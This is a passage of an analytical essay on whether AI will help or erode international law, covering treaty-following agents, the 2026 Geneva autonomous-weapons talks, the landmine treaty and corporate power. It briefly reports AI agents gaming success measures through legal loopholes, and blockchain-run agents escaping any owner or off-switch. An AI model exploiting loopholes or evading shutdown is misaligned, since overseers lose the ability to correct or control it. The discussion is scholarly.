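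Even agents that obey the law may miss its purpose. Kolt points out that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measure of success without achieving its aim. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who expects that an AI told to make the "maximum profit legally" would discover loopholes that people might never notice. An agent that respected only the letter of a treaty could find similar loopholes for a government. Kolt considers it an open question whether designers can build agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. Commercial products offer limited evidence. Scale AI marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that included the norms of humanitarian law, but such training doesn't establish that a model would refuse an unlawful order.

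The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Maas's advice to automate only what is uncontested. It could cover cyberattacks, support for coups and the pre-emptive use of force, which are among the most contested subjects in international law. Having the parties settle the text before any agent applied it might not prevent disputes, because states often agree on words and argue about their meaning later. That is presumably why a special tribunal might be needed.

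### What computed rules might lose

Even a system that worked well might leave out something essential to law. Van den Hoven bases this objection on the philosopher John Searle's idea that law, like money, exists only because people collectively recognise it. Searle imagines a tribe that builds a high wall to keep out intruders. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but everyone continues to treat it as the border. The stones can't physically stop anyone, but they work because people accept that they mark a limit. If people merely had no inclination to cross the line, staying on their side would be a habit, and the line would not be a border in this sense.

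Van den Hoven adds an argument from the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt. A legal rule assumes that people can disobey it, whereas technology often removes that choice. A written rule also leaves room for rival interpretations, which lawyers can argue over in public. Van den Hoven argues that people can't properly recognise a rule as law when nobody can find out how it came about or what it requires, and that if such rules accumulate, they may weaken the whole legal order. She calls for research on how to build legal protection into computational tools, rather than asking lawyers to reject them. She also concedes that societies have accepted inscrutable authorities before, such as the oracles of ancient Greece. Unintelligible rules may therefore be able to count as law, but a state would still find it hard to contest one.

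The objection is weak against drafting software, because governments still read what they sign. It is more serious for computed custom, since a state could be bound by a calculation its lawyers could not check. It applies most fully to technical control. Treaty-following agents avoid part of the objection by keeping a public text, but they would make disobedience much harder, and disobedience is one way international law changes. The old submarine rules lost their authority partly because navies stopped following them. Whether losing this route to change is regrettable depends on the rule. Few people would want governments to remain able to violate a ban on attacking hospitals.

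Kolt has a similar worry to Van den Hoven, who fears a gradual loss starting with the modest tools of 2022, but Kolt considers AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Such agents could change rules faster than anyone could learn them, reason in ways that people couldn't follow, or demand precautions that no human could take. Perfect enforcement could also suppress civil disobedience and punish people before they could challenge an unjust law in court. Kolt notes that AI might write the rules that govern AI, and gives the small existing example of Anthropic crediting several Claude models as contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

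Kolt's examples are domestic and don't fully apply to international law. Perfect enforcement is a more remote danger among states because there is no world government. But Kolt also warns that automated enforcement would give great power to the people who control the agents. Internationally, those people would probably belong to the few governments and companies able to build the best systems, and they could enforce the law strictly against others while exempting themselves.

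## How AI could destroy parts of international law, and what critics say is missing

Maas's forecast of destruction in *International Law Does Not Compute* rests on two premises, that some of the gaps AI opens in the law will be hard to close and that AI's strategic advantages weaken powerful states' reasons to comply. The forecast also needs a third premise, that a regime decays when its gaps stay open and the strongest states stay out or break the rules. Maas concludes that distinct regimes run some risk of obsolescence, but he doesn't predict the end of international law as a whole. For example, a treaty on some weapon could become irrelevant while the rules on diplomatic immunity remained unaffected.

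The first two premises have to hold for the same regime. A gap in refugee law combined with a new temptation to cheat on arms control wouldn't destroy either body of law. This may be why military examples matter so much to the thesis, since states often badly want the weapons that existing rules don't cover.

### Why some gaps stay open

Liu and colleagues defend the first premise more fully in their 2020 article. They argue that lawmakers are constrained by precedent, reason with metaphors from past cases, and have to make new law that makes some sense to ordinary people. Lawmakers also face political obstacles when a technology benefits some parties far more than others, spreads very easily, or has such an unclear future that nobody acts until many people depend on it.

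Some military lawyers distinguish weapons that tolerate regulation from weapons that resist it. Liu and colleagues put cyber-weapons in the second group, because attacks are hard to trace and inspectors would struggle to confirm that a state had given up its malicious code. But Liu and colleagues think political gridlock is the bigger reason no global convention on cyberwar exists. They consider the objection that a political obstacle disrupts politics rather than law, and reply that the failure to agree on a convention still damages the legitimacy of existing law. That seems right, but it makes the claim that technology caused the damage harder to defend, because gridlock can have many other causes.

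One of Maas's historical examples is the United States' former definition of "supercomputers", used largely for export control, which set a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second. In a blog post about his book, Maas notes that the government revised this threshold six times in under a decade, and that it rose from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 by 2001. These revisions kept the rule in use, but a single government made them. If a treaty contained such a number, the parties would have to agree on every revision, and any state that preferred the outdated figure could refuse. A treaty that defined dangerous AI by the computing power used in training would have the same weakness.

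### AI as a weapon against law

In Maas's 2019 argument, international law could fail without anyone intending it. His later work adds deliberate attacks. According to Rayón-Viña, the 2025 book describes AI as a possible "anti-law weapon" that could be used to manipulate public opinion, undermine trust in elections or systematically exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions. For example, a government under investigation by a UN human rights body could use AI to send it thousands of false but plausible complaints about other countries, and a small staff might never get to the real ones.

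The March 2021 paper on automation had already allowed for this in the last three of its ten roles for AI, which Maas calls "differential enabler", "driver of value shifts" and "asymmetric weapon". A differential enabler presumably helps some states much more than others, which is close to the second premise of 2019. A driver of value shifts would change what governments and their publics want from the law, so that a rule would lose support without anyone attacking it. The asymmetric weapon is the closest of the three to the book's anti-law weapon. It may be asymmetric because evidence takes less effort to fabricate than to check.

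Only the last of these roles clearly requires hostile intent. It is also the hardest to tie to AI, since governments spread propaganda and obstructed international bodies long before language models existed. In a convincing case, AI-made disinformation would have led a government to abandon a treaty it would otherwise have kept. Neither of the book's 2026 reviews mentions such a case.

### The autonomous weapons talks

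The negotiations on autonomous weapons offer a better test, because they have gone on for years and concern AI itself. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman traces the campaign to about 2009, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control began its work. A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman calls progress halting at best. Much of the delay came from arguments over the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control".

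In November 2026 the convention's review conference in Geneva could have started negotiations on a binding treaty. Midway through, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Guardian put the number above 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), and reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate the treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The talks collapsed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might contain no legal obligations, an outcome Ziegler (2026) describes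 as minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

This result gives the first premise qualified support. Twelve years after the convention's members took up the subject, they still have no treaty on it, although lawyers who think existing law suffices would deny that this leaves a gap. But Liu and colleagues had used autonomous weapons as an example of a problem that this convention could plausibly accommodate, and most of its members were willing to try. The technology gave rise to disputes over definitions, while the consensus rule let one government block all the others. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian also reported that the convention had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, so it might well have failed to regulate a weapon that contained no AI.

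The evidence for the second premise is stronger. Chesterman observes that the more capable a state is of deploying autonomous weapons, the less willing it has tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments, as we would expect if Maas's argument is right. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had also reported that both Russia and the United States were trying to block binding rules. But Russia is an awkward example of a state resisting the law because of what it could gain from AI, because it is well behind the United States and China in developing AI, and its objections may have had more to do with its war in Ukraine.

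Powerful states don't want every military use of AI. Chesterman, citing the book, writes that a ban on AI in nuclear command and control appears to be gaining support. An AI error there could be catastrophic for the state using the system, so rivals share an interest in avoiding one. The second premise therefore seems strongest for weapons that could give a state an advantage at an acceptable risk to itself.

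The talks provide little evidence about the third premise, because states have never had a treaty on autonomous weapons that could decay. The general law of armed conflict might decay instead, or confidence in the convention as a place to make new law. Chesterman describes one way the general law could decay. Many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. He compares this with NATO's intervention over Kosovo in 1999, which some international lawyers defended as "illegal but legitimate". Russia later cited their arguments to support its purported annexation of Crimea and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An exception made for a friendly state can thus later help a hostile one, and the same could happen with autonomous weapons. In this account, though, governments loosen the rules out of sympathy for Ukraine,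 and AI is only the occasion for doing so.

For now, the Geneva talks are a failed attempt at development. They would become destruction, as Liu and colleagues define it, if the failure continued and damaged the surrounding law. A treaty wouldn't rule that out. Liu and colleagues describe a "Prohibition problem", named after the American ban on alcohol, in which lawmakers ban something, people widely disobey, and lawmakers retreat to restrictions, which they weaken until the law merely endorses what people already do. They had domestic law in mind, but an ambitious ban on autonomous weapons could follow the same course if the states that joined it began to make exceptions for themselves.

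### The landmine treaty and the problem of attribution

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They had decided that they might need the mines, and gave the military threat from Russia as their reason. Anti-personnel mines are simple and old, and no new technology had made the treaty's definitions unclear or its ban harder to monitor.

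The comparison seems to count against Maas's thesis. If AI were a main cause of erosion, regimes that depend on AI-related facts should be suffering more than regimes that don't. Instead, the mine treaty lost members, while the parties to the conventional weapons convention stayed and agreed to keep talking. Two cases can't settle this, and a withdrawal is much easier to see than a treaty that states never signed but would have signed in a calmer decade. But Russia's conduct is a plausible cause of both setbacks. Chesterman remarks that the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point. If so, almost any regime could weaken now, with or without AI.

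The mine treaty also bears on the third premise. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 other states did, and the treaty held together for over 25 years, so a regime can survive for a long time without the great powers. But the countries that withdrew were all close to a powerful outsider that still had the weapon, so the premise may be true mainly of members who feel directly threatened by a state outside the regime.

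Supporters of a mine ban negotiated it outside the UN convention because they couldn't get agreement inside it. The states that wanted a binding treaty in Geneva could do the same with autonomous weapons, or turn to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus and adopted a resolution on the subject in 2023. Russia couldn't veto either course, but it could refuse to join the new treaty, and the United States probably would too. The treaty would then be in roughly the same position as the mine ban treaty.

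None of this refutes the thesis, since AI can worsen a regime's other troubles without being their main cause. To isolate AI's effect, one would want a case where states respected a regime until a particular AI capability led them to evade it. The autonomous weapons talks can't provide such a case, because no regime for those weapons exists yet.

### Power, companies and incentives

Both 2026 reviews of Maas's book complain that it neglects power, but they mean different things by this. Chesterman finds it striking that Maas's discussion of governance disruption "barely touches" on the shift of power from public to private hands, which Chesterman regards as the most important limit on what existing institutions can do about AI. A few firms in a few jurisdictions control the main chokepoints, from computing power to the release of the most advanced models. Chesterman (2025) had already argued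 in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the division between public and private may matter more than the one between East and West or North and South. He noted that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022.

If he is right, the 2019 argument leaves out the important role of companies. Its second premise concerns states' reasons to comply, but a government may want to comply and be unable to make its companies cooperate. For example, it could promise other states not to spread a dangerous capability, and then a company on its territory could release a model that has it. Companies can also push for restraint. In early 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over definitions for military AI, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense quarrelled in public because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked that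 its model Claude not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

Chesterman anticipates the reply that Maas's subject is the technology, not the people and corporations developing it. He considers this inadequate, given how briefly the book discusses regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the bodies that regulate them. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Maas's own lens of sociotechnical change, which Rayón-Viña presents as a correction to approaches that fixate on an algorithm's novelty and underestimate familiar problems such as market power and regulatory capture. If AI gives a handful of companies capabilities that most governments lack, that is a sociotechnical change by Maas's standard and belongs in his account of disruption.

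But Chesterman's criticism seems strongest for civilian AI, where companies decide what to build and when to release it, and weaker for arms control, where states remain the main buyers and users. It was a government that blocked the Geneva talks. Governments can still restrain companies when they choose to. Chesterman points to American export controls on advanced chips, but adds that such power is unreliable. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights (the learned numerical values) of certain advanced models, and its successor declined to enforce the new rule.

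Rayón-Viña, who is more concerned with incentives, praises the diagnosis of governance disruption but finds that Maas says too little about who gains and loses from each reform, or why anyone who benefits from secrecy or fast technological change would voluntarily accept restraint. This isn't entirely fair to the 2019 article, whose second premise is about incentives, but that premise is very general. It groups Russia, China, the United States and arguably several others together as "powerful states", and doesn't explain why one of them would reject a text that another would accept. An account of what each state stood to lose would have had a better chance of predicting what happened on the night of 20 November.

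Maas's most relevant comments are in the blog post he wrote soon after the book's publication, before either review appeared. He points out that many of the book's lessons also apply to domestic law, including when to regulate, how to keep rules flexible and how to approach legal automation. This partly answers Chesterman, because domestic law can bind a company directly and a treaty usually can't. It doesn't answer Rayón-Viña, because a government that fears losing an industry to its rivals may have as little reason to regulate at home as to sign a treaty.

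### Veitch's more radical version

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch goes further than Maas or either reviewer and argues that progress in AI is making law "selectively redundant". In his account, companies first use the law to their advantage. For example, they collect text and images from the internet to train their models and maintain that this is lawful. Copyright holders disagree, but both sides accept that the act must be either legal or illegal. Once the trained system begins to act with some autonomy, Veitch thinks this distinction no longer applies to what it does, because it isn't a legal person, it has no intentions a court could assess, and sanctions don't deter it. He calls this "a-legality", a term he takes from the philosopher Hans Lindahl.

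Veitch's word "selectively" recalls Maas's "distinct" regimes, but the two arguments differ. Maas thinks states could usually write suitable rules but expects politics to stop them. Veitch argues that the rules would fail even if states agreed on them, and that authoritarian governments would be as helpless as democratic ones. In the terms of the 2020 article, the destruction Maas describes is mostly erosion, while Veitch describes something closer to decline, in which the rule of law itself loses its power to constrain.

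The Geneva talks support Maas's view, because they failed when Russia objected to a mandate, before anyone had tried to apply the finished rules to a machine. Veitch's claim about autonomy also does not prove as much as he wants. He compares regulating AI to reading a criminal statute to a horse. But the law can hold a horse's owner responsible even though the horse doesn't understand it, and a treaty can likewise hold a state responsible for the weapons it deploys.

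Veitch's argument is stronger when governments cannot reach an owner. He cites research on AI agents that run on blockchains and control their own money and computing resources, leaving governments with no obvious person to sue or switch to turn off. If such agents became common and capable, they could evade even a treaty that every state sincerely wanted to enforce. However, Liu and colleagues recall that the early internet's anonymous communication across borders also seemed beyond the jurisdiction of states, but only for a time.
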